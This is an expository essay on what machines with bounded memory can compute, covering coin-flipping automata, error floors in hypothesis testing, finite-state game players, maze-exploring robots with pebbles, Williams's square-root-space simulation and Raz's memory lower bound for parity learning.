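Suppose a deterministic machine reads the string once from left to right. It has a fixed number of states, so two different numbers of a's, say i and j, must leave it in the same state. If it then reads i b's, it gives the same answer in both cases, although the numbers of a's and b's match in only one. A deterministic machine can't solve the problem even if it can move back and forth along the string.

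Freivalds (1981), in *Probabilistic Two-Way Machines*, proved that a machine that can move both ways and flip coins can solve it with a small chance of error. Lipton (2009), in *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness*, explains the method. The machine first checks that all the a's come before the b's, and that the number of a's and the number of b's leave the same remainder when divided by 1,000. It rejects the string if either check fails. Otherwise, the two numbers are equal or at least 1,000 apart.

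The machine then reads the string repeatedly, flipping a coin for every letter. If all the coins for the a's come up heads in a pass and at least one coin for the b's comes up tails, the a's get a point. In the opposite case, the b's get a point. When one side reaches 100 points, the machine accepts the string if the other side has at least one point and rejects it otherwise.

If the two sides have equal numbers of letters, they are equally likely to score, and the chance of a 100–0 result is 1 in 2^99. If the numbers differ, the side with fewer letters needs at least 1,000 fewer heads, so it is at least 2^1000 times as likely to score, and the other side almost certainly has no points when the race ends. The machine needs fewer than 20 bits for the remainders, the scores and its place in the procedure, however long the string is.

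But points are very rare. With 50 a's and 50 b's, the machine has to read the string about 10^17 times on average. At a billion letters a second, that takes about 340 years.

Greenberg and Weiss (1986), in *A Lower Bound for Probabilistic Algorithms for Finite State Machines*, proved that every such machine needs exponential expected time for this problem. *Two-way finite automata with quantum and classical states* notes that a similar result holds for every problem that deterministic finite machines can't solve. It also shows that a machine with a small quantum memory can compare the a's and b's in expected time proportional to the fourth power of the string's length. According to *Affine automata verifiers* (2021), coins don't help if the string contains only one kind of letter, so even with exponential time a coin-flipping machine can't check whether the number of a's is a perfect square.

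Anne Condon and Richard Lipton used a version of the race in 1989 to show that some questions about finite machines with coins are undecidable. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) gives their proof. The machine now reads its input only once. The input is supposed to contain many copies of the complete history of some other computation, which may use unlimited memory. The machine checks a copy by using coin races to compare numbers in neighbouring parts of it. It accepts some input with high probability if the other computation halts, and rejects every input with high probability if it doesn't. An algorithm that decides whether such a machine accepts any input with high probability would therefore solve Turing's halting problem.

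Rote proves that the question is undecidable even for one particular machine with 11 states, where only the probabilities of its starting states vary. This is consistent with the first section's claim about closed machines, because here the input can be of any length and serves as unlimited memory. If a closed machine flips coins with known odds, we can still calculate its chance of halting from its rule.

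### A floor under the error

Some tasks have no end, and for these a shortage of memory can limit accuracy instead of running time. Suppose a machine watches an endless series of flips of a coin that is either biased towards heads or biased towards tails. After each flip the machine names one of the two. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how often it must be wrong in the long run if it has m states and follows a fixed rule, which may itself involve chance. If the two possibilities are equally likely at the start, the error can't be less than

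1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2))

The number γ measures how strongly a single flip can favour one possibility over the other. If the coin comes up heads with probability p under one possibility and a smaller probability q under the other, then γ = p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)).

If a coin comes up heads either 60% or 40% of the time, γ is 2.25, and a machine with 3 bits, or eight states, is wrong at least 5.5% of the time, however many flips it sees. A machine that could count the flips exactly and go with the majority would do about as well after 61 flips, and could keep improving. With 4 bits, the minimum error rate is 0.23%. If the coin comes up heads either 51% or 49% of the time, the minimum error rate for eight states is 43%, not much better than guessing.

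Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, set out the proof. For each state, compare the share of time the machine spends there with the heads-biased coin to the share it spends there with the other coin. If we put the states in order of this ratio, it can grow by a factor of at most γ from one state to the next, so the largest ratio is at most γ^(m−1) times the smallest. The machine must therefore spend some time in the wrong states with either coin. If α and β are its error rates with the two coins, then

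αβ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − β) / γ^(m−1)

Setting α = β gives the floor. More flips don't help, because the shares of time settle down to fixed values.

Hellman and Cover also described machines whose error is as close to the floor as you like. For the 60/40 coin, the eight states form a row, and the machine moves one place right on heads and one place left on tails. At either end, it acts on a flip that would take it back towards the middle only with a small probability. It therefore spends nearly all its time at the two ends, and about 17 times as much at the correct end as at the wrong one. Lowering the probability of leaving brings the error closer to the floor, but the machine then takes longer to recover from an early mistake.

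How much memory randomisation saves depends on whether you fix the memory size or the problem first. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proves that for any number of states there are problems on which every deterministic rule does little better than guessing, while a randomised rule with two states is almost always right. But *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) shows that for any one problem, deterministic rules need only a fixed number of bits more than randomised ones to do better, however much memory the randomised ones have. For a machine with a large memory, those extra bits are a negligible fraction of the total.

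The error floor can stay the same even if an opponent changes the coin's bias before every flip. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) let the opponent see all past flips and states but limited the bias to one of two ranges. If the chance of heads is always at least 60% in one case and at most 40% in the other, their result gives the same 5.5% floor for eight states.

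An outside clock removes the floor. Berg and colleagues describe a method, published by Thomas Cover in 1969, in which a four-state machine alternates between looking for runs of heads and runs of tails. It stores only its current answer and whether the current run is unbroken, and it changes its answer when it finds a complete run of the other kind. The clock sets the length each run must reach, which slowly increases. If the lengths grow at the right rate, a heads-biased coin will complete infinitely many runs of heads but only finitely many runs of tails, so the machine eventually settles on the right answer. The clock has to keep counting flips, so it needs more and more memory outside the machine's two bits.

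## Game players, maze robots and workers with notebooks

The proof of the 2^B bound assumes that the machine gets no outside help, such as the clock that Cover's four-state machine relied on. But most machines interact with something, such as an opponent, a building or a sheet of paper. Such a machine may act differently when it returns to an earlier state, because its surroundings have changed. You can often recover the bound by treating the machine and its surroundings as one larger machine and adding their bits together.

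### Two machines in a repeated game

Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* surveys what happens when finite machines play games against each other. Each machine has a starting state, a rule that gives its move in each state, and a rule that gives its next state from its current state and the other player's move. For example, the strategy "tit for tat", which starts with a friendly move and then copies the opponent's last move, needs two states.

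A player of this kind is not closed, because it receives a new input every round, but two of them playing each other form a closed system, because each player's only input is the other's moves. If one has m₁ states and the other has m₂, the pair has m₁ × m₂ joint states, so its memory in bits is the sum of the two players' memories. Each joint state determines both moves and the next joint state, so the pair must repeat a joint state within m₁ × m₂ rounds and then cycle.

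Suppose one player alternates between two moves and the other repeats a pattern of three, each ignoring the other. They return to their joint starting state after six rounds, the longest cycle possible with two and three states. If the second player repeats a pattern of four moves instead, they return after only four rounds, because four is a multiple of two, although two and four states allow a cycle of up to eight.

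### Too few states to count the rounds

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Say they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so both defect. They also defect in every round if they play a known number of rounds. In the last round, their choices can't affect any later round, so both defect. The second-to-last round then has no effect on the last, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone, and here every equilibrium leads to defection in every round. Neyman contrasts this with experiments, in which people do cooperate to some extent.

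To act on this backward reasoning, a player has to know when the last round has come. Suppose the game has 100 rounds, and both players use a two-state machine that cooperates until the other player defects and defects from then on. A player could gain a point by defecting only in round 100. Defecting any earlier gains one point at once but loses at least two afterwards. A machine that cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects needs 100 states. Its partner makes the same move every time, so if the machine returned to an earlier state before round 100, it would repeat the same moves and never defect. If both players have 6 bits of memory, each has only 64 states, so neither can profit from using a different machine, and cooperation in all 100 rounds is an equilibrium. With 7 bits, or 128 states, either player could count to 100 and profit by defecting in the last round, so this would no longer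 be an equilibrium.

Neyman proved in 1985 that cooperation can survive even between players who have enough states to count the rounds, which takes only T states in a game of T rounds. For any whole number k, if T is large enough, players with between T^(1/k) and T^k states have an equilibrium in which their average payoff is within 1/k of what full cooperation would give. These equilibria typically require players to follow a complicated pattern of moves, which uses up the states they would need for counting. The players also choose their machines at random before the game. The theorem applies to long games, and we can't tell from it whether 100 rounds is long enough.

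Much larger memories bring back the original problem. If a player has a separate state for every possible history of the opponent's moves, it can carry out any strategy, so the limit on its memory makes no difference. A 100-round prisoner's dilemma has 2^100 − 1 such histories, ranging from 0 to 99 moves long, so 100 bits are enough.

### Predicting an opponent that repeats itself

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Repetition is dangerous because an opponent who has worked out your cycle can win every round. But Neyman explains a theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath showing that exploiting a cycle this way takes an enormous memory.

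Suppose you flip a coin 1,000 times before the game and build the results into your machine's fixed rule, so that it repeats them in order. It needs 10 bits to keep its place in the list. Your opponent has 20 bits, or about a million states, but hasn't seen the list. Each guess has an even chance of being right, so from any particular state, the opponent's chance of guessing at least 600 of the next 1,000 coins correctly is less than one in a billion. The opponent is in one of its million states whenever the list restarts, and the chance that even one of them does this well is less than one in a thousand. To win nearly every round, the opponent needs a number of states that grows exponentially with yours, which against 1,000 states means on the order of 1,000 bits.

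Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, use the same game to study players who each commit in advance to an infinite sequence of moves and so cannot react to each other. They argue that a machine with finite memory and no true randomness can only produce sequences of the form xyyy…, an opening x followed by a block y that repeats forever. They measure a player's computational power by the length of y, and present the model as an abstraction of AI agents such as language models with fixed weights.

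Their main theorem concerns two players whose blocks become very long while the relative difference in length shrinks toward zero. The players can get as close as we like to an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if the lengths are never exactly equal, but in some games they can't if the lengths are identical.

Matching pennies shows why. If both blocks have 100 moves, the player who wants a match could win every round by copying the other's block, and the other player could do the same by reversing each move in the first player's block. They can't both win every round, so at least one of them always has a reason to change. If the blocks have 100 and 101 moves, each position in one block is paired with each position in the other exactly once every 10,100 rounds, so only the proportion of heads in each block matters. The player with 100 moves can show heads exactly half the time, while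 the player with 101 can show 51 heads and 50 tails, an imbalance from which an opponent can gain at most one point per 101 rounds.

This balance disappears if the players may also choose shorter blocks. The player with the higher maximum can then copy or reverse the other's block, so it has reason to change its own block unless it already wins almost every round. The other player can always break even by showing the same side every time, so no equilibrium exists. Li and Deng interpret this as trade because the players keep adjusting their strategies. That is a loose use of the word, since no goods change hands in the model, but the mathematics about block lengths does not depend on it.

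### A trap for any robot

Research on robots in mazes extends the repetition argument, because the designer of a maze can exploit a robot's limited memory. The maze is a graph of rooms joined by corridors, and the robot must go through every corridor. The rooms have no names, but the corridors in each room are numbered. The robot sees how many corridors there are and which one it came in by, then chooses the next one according to its state. Lothar Budach proved in the 1970s that no robot with a fixed number of states can explore every maze.

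A robot that reads corridor numbers is not closed, but the maze's designer can make its input uninformative. If every room has three corridors, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and each corridor has the same number at both ends, then all rooms look alike, so the robot's moves depend only on its state. A robot with K states makes an opening sequence of moves and then repeats a cycle. The opening and one pass of the cycle together have at most K moves. A designer who knows the robot's rule can work out these moves and build a maze in which they lead the robot around a loop.

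Take a robot with three states that chooses corridors 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on. Put it in a maze with four rooms:

| Corridor number | Rooms it joins |
|---|---|
| 0 | A and B; C and D |
| 1 | B and C; A and D |
| 2 | A and C; B and D |

From A, the robot goes to B, then C, then back to A in the same state as at the start, so it never enters D. Wherever it starts, it misses one room. Each trap is built for a particular robot. In this one, a robot with only two states that alternates between corridors 0 and 1 would visit all four rooms, although it would never use the corridors numbered 2.

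*An overview of space lower bounds for graph exploration via reduced automata* (Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and colleagues, 2005) describes the general construction in detail. It turns the robot's own rule into a map. Each state is a dot, with an arrow to the next state labelled with the corridor the robot takes. The dots and arrows form a path that leads into a loop. In the maze, the dots become rooms and the arrows become corridors. A robot at the start of the path follows its own diagram and never leaves it, so you can attach corridors it will never use.

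This doesn't work directly if the robot uses the same corridor twice in a row, because that takes it back to the room it just left. The designer first deletes these round trips from the sequence, builds the loop, and then adds the detours as dead ends. In a worked example from the slides for *Graph Exploration By A Finite Automaton* (2004), a 12-state robot makes four opening moves and then repeats 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 2 forever. Deleting 3, 3 brings together a 2, 2, which is also deleted. The last 2 then cancels with the first 2 of the next repetition, leaving only two of the eight moves, 3 and 1.

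Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and colleagues (2005) proved in *Graph Exploration by a Finite Automaton* that every K-state robot has such a trap with at most K + 1 rooms, as in the four-room example. A robot that can explore every maze with up to n rooms therefore needs at least n states, or log₂ n bits of memory. For a million rooms, it needs at least 20 bits.

They also showed that a robot needs memory proportional to D · log d in mazes with d corridors per room and a diameter of at most D (the number of corridors between the two rooms farthest apart). For the lower limit, they folded the trap so that its diameter is at most 4 · log_(d−1) K + 2. With D = 20 and d = 4, this traps every robot with up to 140 states, so a robot needs at least 8 bits. For the upper limit, the robot can search every route up to a certain length, then every route one corridor longer, and so on, while storing only the numbers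 of the corridors that lead back to the start. In the same example, storing these numbers takes about 40 bits.

### Coins, pebbles and labels

A robot can escape from all these traps by choosing a corridor at random in every room, without storing anything. *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents* (Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm, 2018) cites a result by Romas Aleliunas and others that a random walk of n^5 · log n steps visits every room in a maze of n rooms with high probability. But to stop after that many steps, the robot must be given n and needs a counter, which takes about 36 bits for 100 rooms.

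Omer Reingold showed that a robot does not need the coin. His method calculates a sequence of turns, each relative to the corridor the robot came in by, that explores every maze with n rooms in polynomial time. The calculation needs memory proportional to log n, and the K + 1 trap shows that this can be improved by at most a constant factor. Reingold's robot also has to be given n to stop.

Stopping is difficult because the robot may not recognise a room it has visited before. In a ring of identical rooms, a robot that keeps going forward visits them all but cannot tell when it has come full circle. If it can drop a pebble at the start, it can stop when it reaches the pebble again.

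Pebbles can also make up for missing memory. Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen showed that a robot with a fixed number of states and two pebbles can explore a maze of any size on a square grid, provided it can tell compass directions. Frank Hoffmann proved that one pebble is not enough. The pebbles help because their positions store information. A robot with 100 states in a maze with 10,000 rooms has a million possible combinations of state and location, so without pebbles it must finish within a million moves or never. Each pebble can lie in any room or be with the robot, which adds about 13 bits. With two distinguishable pebbles there are about 10^14 joint states, although the robot itself still has only 100.

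In mazes of arbitrary shape, no fixed number of pebbles is enough, but the number needed grows very slowly with the size of the maze. Disser and colleagues proved that in a maze of n rooms, a robot with constant memory needs a number of distinguishable pebbles proportional to log log n. Squaring n adds only one to log₂ log₂ n.

Their algorithm starts by running Reingold's method with too little memory for the whole maze. With *a* bits of memory, the robot still visits a number of different rooms that is exponential in *a*. It can retrace this walk, so it can use the rooms along it as a tape, with pebbles as the marks. This gives it enough extra memory to run Reingold's method again and take a longer walk, which can hold more information. The robot repeats this process with longer and longer walks. If a walk contains fewer rooms than the memory should allow, the robot must have seen the whole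 maze. It can then stop and return to the start without being told *n*.

Replacing the pebbles with more robots reduces the number by at most a constant factor, even though a robot can do anything a pebble can. The designer builds barriers that the robots can pass only if they stay close together. A group that stays together soon falls into a repeating pattern of joint states and relative positions, and the designer can trap it in much the same way as a single robot.

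A helper can also put the information into the maze beforehand. Cohen, Fraigniaud and colleagues showed in *Label-guided graph exploration by a finite automaton* that if the helper suitably marks each room with one of three labels, a single robot with a fixed number of states can explore every maze. Unlike pebbles, these labels never change, so they add no joint states, but they help the robot make better use of the existing ones.

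### A worker with a notebook

A worker with a notebook has a more convenient store than a robot with pebbles. Suppose she writes a binary number on a line and repeatedly adds one to it. As the binary counter did, she moves left from the last digit until she has turned a 0 or a blank space into a 1. Then she moves right until she has passed the last digit, steps back onto it and starts again. She only has to remember whether she is adding one or returning to the last digit, which takes one bit.

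A closed machine with one bit must halt or repeat a state within two steps, but the worker can go on for as long as she has paper. She keeps returning to the same state of mind, but the number in her notebook keeps growing, so she and the notebook together never repeat a state.

A finite control with an unlimited supply of paper is a Turing machine, and Turing based his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. With unlimited paper, the control's own B bits don't limit how long it can run before halting. A finite notebook does impose a limit, but a far higher one than B bits alone would. A notebook with 100 pages of 2,000 characters, each chosen from 64 symbols, holds 1.2 million bits, which are added to the worker's own bits in the exponent.

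B must include everything the agent can write to and read back, such as the worker's notebook, the robot's pebbles and the files an AI agent saves for later. It also includes an opponent who plays tit for tat, because the agent can store a bit by making a move and read it back when the opponent copies that move in the next round. A printout the agent never sees again doesn't count. The text of a reference book doesn't count either, because it never changes, but the page the book is open to does.

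### Clocks and new input

A clock is different because the agent can read it but not write to it. An ordinary clock with hands has only 43,200 readings, one for each second in 12 hours, so it adds fewer than 16 bits. If the clock also shows the date and its years never run out, it needs unlimited memory, as Cover's clock did, and the system of agent and clock never repeats. For this reason, *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* distinguishes agents whose rules don't implicitly depend on how many steps have passed.

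New input can have the same effect. A machine that waits for a doorbell and then halts needs only one bit, yet it could wait for a million years. The bound would allow a closed machine with one bit only two steps. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) includes new input in its definition of an agent with finitely many states, where the next state depends on the last state, the last action and a new observation. The paper measures how much the agent's performance can differ between visits to the same state, a difference that could not arise in a closed deterministic machine.

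But input doesn't give the agent more memory, so the repetition argument still limits what it can do with a long stream. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* describes an agent that reads 0s and 1s and must signal whenever the number of 1s so far is a perfect square. No agent with finitely many states can do this. If the input is all 1s, the gaps between required signals keep growing, and eventually one is longer than the number of states. The agent must then repeat a state within that gap without signalling in between, and because the input never changes, it will never signal again. By contrast, an agent that must signal on every k-th symbol needs only k states.

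### Is an extendable computer a Turing machine?

In March 2025, LessWrong users debated whether a real computer can be Turing-equivalent, meaning able to do whatever a Turing machine can. *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?* (Noosphere89, 2025) shared and defended an essay that says it can. According to the essay, a Turing machine uses only a finite stretch of tape at any moment. It needs memory that its own description doesn't limit, even if physics or money does. If a counting program runs out of space, you can move it to a computer with more memory and run it unchanged. But a finite-state machine that counts to a million has that limit in its design, so counting higher requires a new machine.

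The user jbash replied that the definition requires a tape that never runs out, and no device has one. Programs for the 6502, a processor in many early home computers, cannot address more than 64 kilobytes, however much memory is attached. Every other real machine has a limit too, and some problems involve single numbers too long for any memory anyone could build. For jbash, a useful sense of "can" has to take resources into account, as cryptographers do when they assume that an attacker can't carry out more than a certain number of operations in the time available.

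Another user, β-redex, pointed out that the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, and proved the 2^B bound for any physical computer. β-redex was more interested in why Turing machines are still such good models of real computers. One reason may be that most practical problems fit into the available memory, and we can easily predict which ones won't. Noosphere89 accepted that a computer with a fixed number of atoms could be described as a finite-state machine, but objected that its software would then be tied to one size of memory.

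Noosphere89 called the disagreement with jbash basically a dispute about definitions, and that seems mostly right, since one of them was describing programs and the other devices. They also disagreed about physics. Noosphere89 thought a universal computer would be easy to build with unlimited energy, while jbash doubted that energy always converts into memory, since enough energy in a small space makes a black hole.

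For the length of a task, the label matters less than how much memory the device gets before it finishes. If someone adds memory during the run, the memory is no longer fixed and the original bound doesn't apply. But if the machine's own state determines when it gets more, and the total never exceeds some larger number of bits, the proof works with that larger number. On this question jbash and β-redex are right about every particular computer, even if nobody can say in advance how much memory its owner will add, up to the limit of what the universe can store.

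### Tasks with no end

A thermostat can work for decades with one bit of memory. It turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. In between it leaves the heating as it is, so it has to store whether the heating is on. It returns to the same two states thousands of times a year. Like the traffic light in the first section, it has a standing task with no set length, so the 2^B limit on task length doesn't apply. We can instead judge the agent by how well it does over time, for example by its long-run average reward per step, one of the measures Abel and colleagues suggest.

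Some maze robots have standing tasks too. In *More Efficient Periodic Traversal in Anonymous Undirected Graphs*, Czyzowicz, Dobrev and colleagues study agents with constant memory that must keep visiting every room at regular intervals. If the maze is a tree, with no closed loops, the robot doesn't have to remember anything. It leaves each room by the next corridor after the one it came in by. This takes it through every corridor once in each direction and back to the start, and then it repeats the route.

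The robot needs more memory if it must stop when it has finished, although it covers the same ground. Disser and colleagues report that in a tree with n rooms, a robot that must stop needs at least on the order of log log log n bits, or on the order of log n if it must stop where it started. Likewise, if the thermostat must switch itself off after exactly a year and has no outside clock, it has to count 31,536,000 seconds, so its memory grows from 1 bit to 26.

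## Computations and learners short of memory

The LessWrong commenter who raised the 2^B bound also said that some tasks need more memory than a person has, however long they live. But long tasks don't always need much memory, since a short counter is enough for the Tower of Hanoi. Computer scientists study the worst case by asking how many bits are enough for every computation of T steps.

A Turing machine computation that takes T steps can always be done with about T bits of memory, because the machine can reach at most one new cell on each of its tapes per step. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant reduced this to about T/log T bits in *On Time Versus Space* (1977). For decades, most researchers seem to have believed that no method could reduce it to T^c for any c < 1. Then Williams proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) that about √(T log T) bits are enough.

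Both results apply to Turing machines with several tapes, each with its own head. Williams's theorem covers yes-or-no problems, and its bit count excludes the input. The machine can't write on the input but can reread it any number of times, like the reference book in the previous section.

### Cutting the run into blocks

Hopcroft and his colleagues cut the run into blocks of b steps and the tapes into blocks of b cells. They showed how to rebuild any machine so that its heads move to a new tape block only at the end of a time block. The rebuilt machine needs one extra tape and is slower by only a constant factor. What happens during a time block then depends only on the control state and head positions at the end of the previous time block, and on the contents of the tape blocks under the heads, as the machine last left them.

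Each time block therefore depends on a small, fixed number of earlier ones. A simulator can erase a block's contents and recompute them later from those earlier blocks. Hopcroft and his colleagues saved their factor of log T by scheduling what to store and when to erase it. Other researchers later proved that such schedules can't save much more, and Williams calls this a major obstacle to improving the 1977 result.

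Williams uses the same blocks but arranges them as a tree. The final time block, which contains the answer, is at the top. The blocks it depends on are below it, then the blocks those depend on, and so on back to the start of the run. The same block can appear in many places, so the tree is too big to write down, but the simulator can work out any part of it when needed. The obvious method goes down one branch at a time and stores a few blocks of b bits at every level. The tree has about T/b levels, so this takes about T bits and saves no memory.

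In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz published a method that uses the same few blocks of memory at every level, plus about log b bits per level to keep its place. Up to a constant factor, the total is

b + (T/b) · log b

Larger blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. The two are about equal when b is √(T log T), which gives Williams's bound.

The tape blocks that the heads will visit aren't known in advance, so the simulator guesses whether each head moves one block left, one block right or not at all at the end of each time block. These guesses take only a few bits per time block. If a guess is wrong, the simulation of some block contradicts it, the whole tree evaluates to "fail", and the simulator tries the next guess.

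Other researchers had proposed the tree problem in the hope of proving that some fast computations need a lot of memory. Williams thinks it was lucky that Cook and Mertz found their method before he connected the problem to running time. He suspects that if he had made the connection first, people would have taken it as a sign that no such method existed.

### Computing in memory that is already full

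Cook and Mertz's method can use memory that already holds other data, and restore that data afterwards. Suppose two registers hold 3 and 1 from unfinished work elsewhere in the tree, and the program has to use them to multiply 2 by 4. It works with remainders after division by 5, so the answer should be 3, the remainder of 8. The program multiplies the registers' original values by 1, 2, 4 and 3 in turn. Each time, it adds 2 to the first register and 4 to the second, then multiplies the two results.

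| Multiplier | Leftovers after multiplying | After adding 2 and 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 2 |

The products add up to 7, which leaves 2 when divided by 5. This matches four times the right answer, 3, since 4 × 3 = 12 also leaves 2. To divide by 4, the program multiplies by 4, because 4 × 4 = 16 leaves 1. This gives 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves 3. The registers' original values, 3 and 1, don't affect the result because the four multipliers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 30, and both sums leave 0. After each row, the program subtracts the 2 and the 4 so that it can restore the registers to their original values at the end.

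Simulating a block of steps is more complicated than multiplying two numbers. But we can write any function of bits as a sum of products, and the trick works for each product. Longer products need more rows and a prime larger than 5.

The method saves memory by repeating work. In the tree, the 2 and the 4 are the values of blocks one level down, and the program has no room to store them. It must compute each one twice per row, once to add it and once to subtract it, which makes eight times each over four rows. Asadi and Cleve (2026) explain in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* how this repetition multiplies from level to level. With m rows, the program computes each value r levels down (2m)^r times. With four rows and ten levels, that is more than a billion times.

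Asadi and Cleve avoid much of this repetition by using more memory. They divide the tree into smaller trees of r levels and store the 2^r values at the bottom of each by adding them to registers already in use. The program then computes each of these values only 2m times per evaluation of the smaller tree. For a standard version of the problem with an input of length n, Cook and Mertz's method needs about log n · log log n bits and n^(log log n) steps. Asadi and Cleve's needs slightly more than (log n)^(1+ε) bits and about n^(1/ε) steps, for any positive ε. Choosing a smaller ε reduces the memory needed but increases the number of steps.

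### What a million bits guarantee

Williams's theorem also guarantees that a machine with B bits of memory, not counting the memory that holds the input, can be programmed to carry out any computation of up to about B²/log B steps. The table gives the guarantees for a million bits, ignoring constant factors, which could change the numbers considerably.

| Method | Bits that are enough for T steps | Steps guaranteed with a million bits |
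|---|---|---|
| Store every cell | T | 1 million |
| Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant | T/log T | 25 million |
| Williams | √(T log T) | 29 billion |

At a billion steps a second, 29 billion steps take 29 seconds. The 2^B bound for the same million bits of memory is 2^1,000,000 steps. Some computations with lengths between these two numbers fit into a million bits, and others may not.

But the 29 billion steps are those of the original program, and the low-memory version can take exponentially longer. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) gives a running time of 2^O(√(T log T)) for this version. At the limit of the guarantee, √(T log T) equals B, so the running time is exponential in B, like the 2^B bound. A program that takes 29 seconds with plenty of memory could then take longer than the galactic evolution Minsky describes, so only an agent with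 an unlimited lifespan, as in the comment, could rely on the guarantee.

Williams doesn't know how to extend his theorem to all random-access machines, which can jump to any memory address in one step, as ordinary computers do, because a block of steps there can depend on very many earlier blocks. The theorem still applies, with slightly more memory, if a program can calculate in advance which addresses it will use. Henzinger and colleagues describe a manuscript from OpenAI that reports a simulation of T random-access steps with about T^(4/5) bits of memory, ignoring logarithmic factors.

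The known saving is also smaller if the original machine flips coins. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (Ben Daniel, 2026) shows that a deterministic machine can use about T/√(log T) bits to reproduce T steps of a coin-flipping machine that has a small chance of error. Again ignoring constant factors, a million bits are enough to reproduce about five million steps.

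Williams also uses his theorem to show that some problems solvable with s bits of memory take more than s^1.9 steps on any multitape machine. If every such problem could be solved within s^1.9 steps, then by his theorem about s^0.95 bits would be enough for all of them, if we ignore logarithms. But by the space hierarchy theorem, some of them need more memory than that. The same argument works for any exponent below 2. This bound is far below the exponential time that many researchers expect some of these problems to need, but Williams describes it as the first general result of its kind.

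### Learning a hidden rule

A learner that sees each piece of evidence only once can need far more memory. Raz (2016) proved this for parity learning, where the learner must find a hidden string of n bits from a stream of examples. Each example gives a random set of positions in the string and whether the number of 1s at those positions is odd or even.

Suppose the string has three bits. The learner learns that positions 1 and 2 together contain an odd number of 1s, that all three positions contain an even number, and that positions 2 and 3 contain an odd number. Adding position 3 to the first selection changed odd to even, so position 3 holds a 1. Position 2 therefore holds a 0 and position 1 holds a 1, so the string is 101.

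This is Gaussian elimination, the school algebra method of combining equations until each contains a single unknown. With 1,000 unknown bits, the learner needs 1,000 equations that don't follow from one another, which takes about 1,002 random examples on average. Storing each equation takes 1,001 bits, one for each position and one for the answer, so the learner needs about a million bits of memory.

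*Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) describes a version that needs a quarter as much memory. After k useful examples, the learner has rewritten them so that each of the first k positions appears in exactly one equation. It doesn't have to store that part of the equations, because the pattern is always the same. This leaves n − k positions in each of k equations, or k(n − k) bits, which is at most n²/4. For 1,000 positions, that is 250,000 bits. The learner has to discard about half the examples to keep to the pattern, so it needs about 2,000.

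At the other extreme, the learner can try every possible string. It keeps one candidate, tests it on new examples and moves on to the next candidate at the first wrong prediction. A wrong candidate lasts two examples on average. The learner accepts a candidate that passes about 1,020 tests in a row, so it only has to store the candidate and a 10-bit counter. But it needs about 2^1000 examples on average.

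Some learners fall between these extremes. Raz points out that the learner can ignore every example that selects any of the last n/4 positions. It then has a smaller problem to solve, but it must wait a long time for suitable examples. Once it has found the first 3n/4 bits, finding the rest is easy. The same method works with any number of positions in place of n/4. The table gives the memory this method requires for n = 1,000, excluding a few hundred bits for the answers and counters.

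| Positions an example must leave out | Memory in bits | Average number of examples | Time at a billion examples a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 250,000 | 2,000 | 2 microseconds |
| last 10 | 245,000 | 2 million | 2 milliseconds |
| last 20 | 240,000 | 2 billion | 2 seconds |
| last 50 | 226,000 | 2 × 10^18 | 68 years |
| last 250 | 141,000 | 3 × 10^78 | 9 × 10^61 years |

With this method, a learner that is 2% short of memory takes a thousand times as long, and one that is 10% short takes decades instead of microseconds. The shortage makes the task impractical but not impossible, whereas in the coin-naming task it kept the error from falling below a certain level. Repeating a memory state doesn't force the learner into a loop, because new examples keep arriving from outside.

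### Why no method avoids the cost

Raz proved that every learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples exponential in n. More precisely, for any c below 1/20 there is a positive number α such that a learner with cn² bits and at most 2^(αn) examples finds the string with probability of order 2^(−αn) or less. For 1,000 positions, n²/25 is 40,000 bits. The theorem doesn't specify α, so it gives no exact number of examples for this case. It also doesn't establish how many examples the best learner needs with, say, 100,000 bits.

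Raz's proof relies on counting states, as the 2^B bound does. Suppose each of a learner's states corresponds to a set of equations, and choose one state with 200 independent equations. To reach it, the learner has to get those equations, or combinations of them, from random examples. At each of 200 points, it needs an example that fits with the equations of both its current state and the chosen state, and a random example does so with probability at most 1/2^600. Even with 2^100 examples, which allow very many choices of when these 200 events happen, the learner reaches the chosen state with probability at most 1/2^100,000.

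A learner with 40,000 bits has 2^40,000 states at any moment, far too few to make up for such small chances, so it will almost certainly never reach any state with 200 equations. It needs 1,000 to determine the string. The hard part of Raz's proof is showing that learners whose states don't correspond to sets of equations can't do much better.

### Examples that cannot be reread

The proof depends on the learner's inability to go back to an old example. The learner can wait for a new one that is equally informative, but the new example will select different positions. Raz contrasts this with ordinary computation, where a machine can reread its input at any time and the input doesn't count towards its memory. When he wrote, the best lower bounds proved on the time such a machine needs when it is short of memory were less than quadratic, whereas he proved that a learner short of memory needs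 exponentially many examples.

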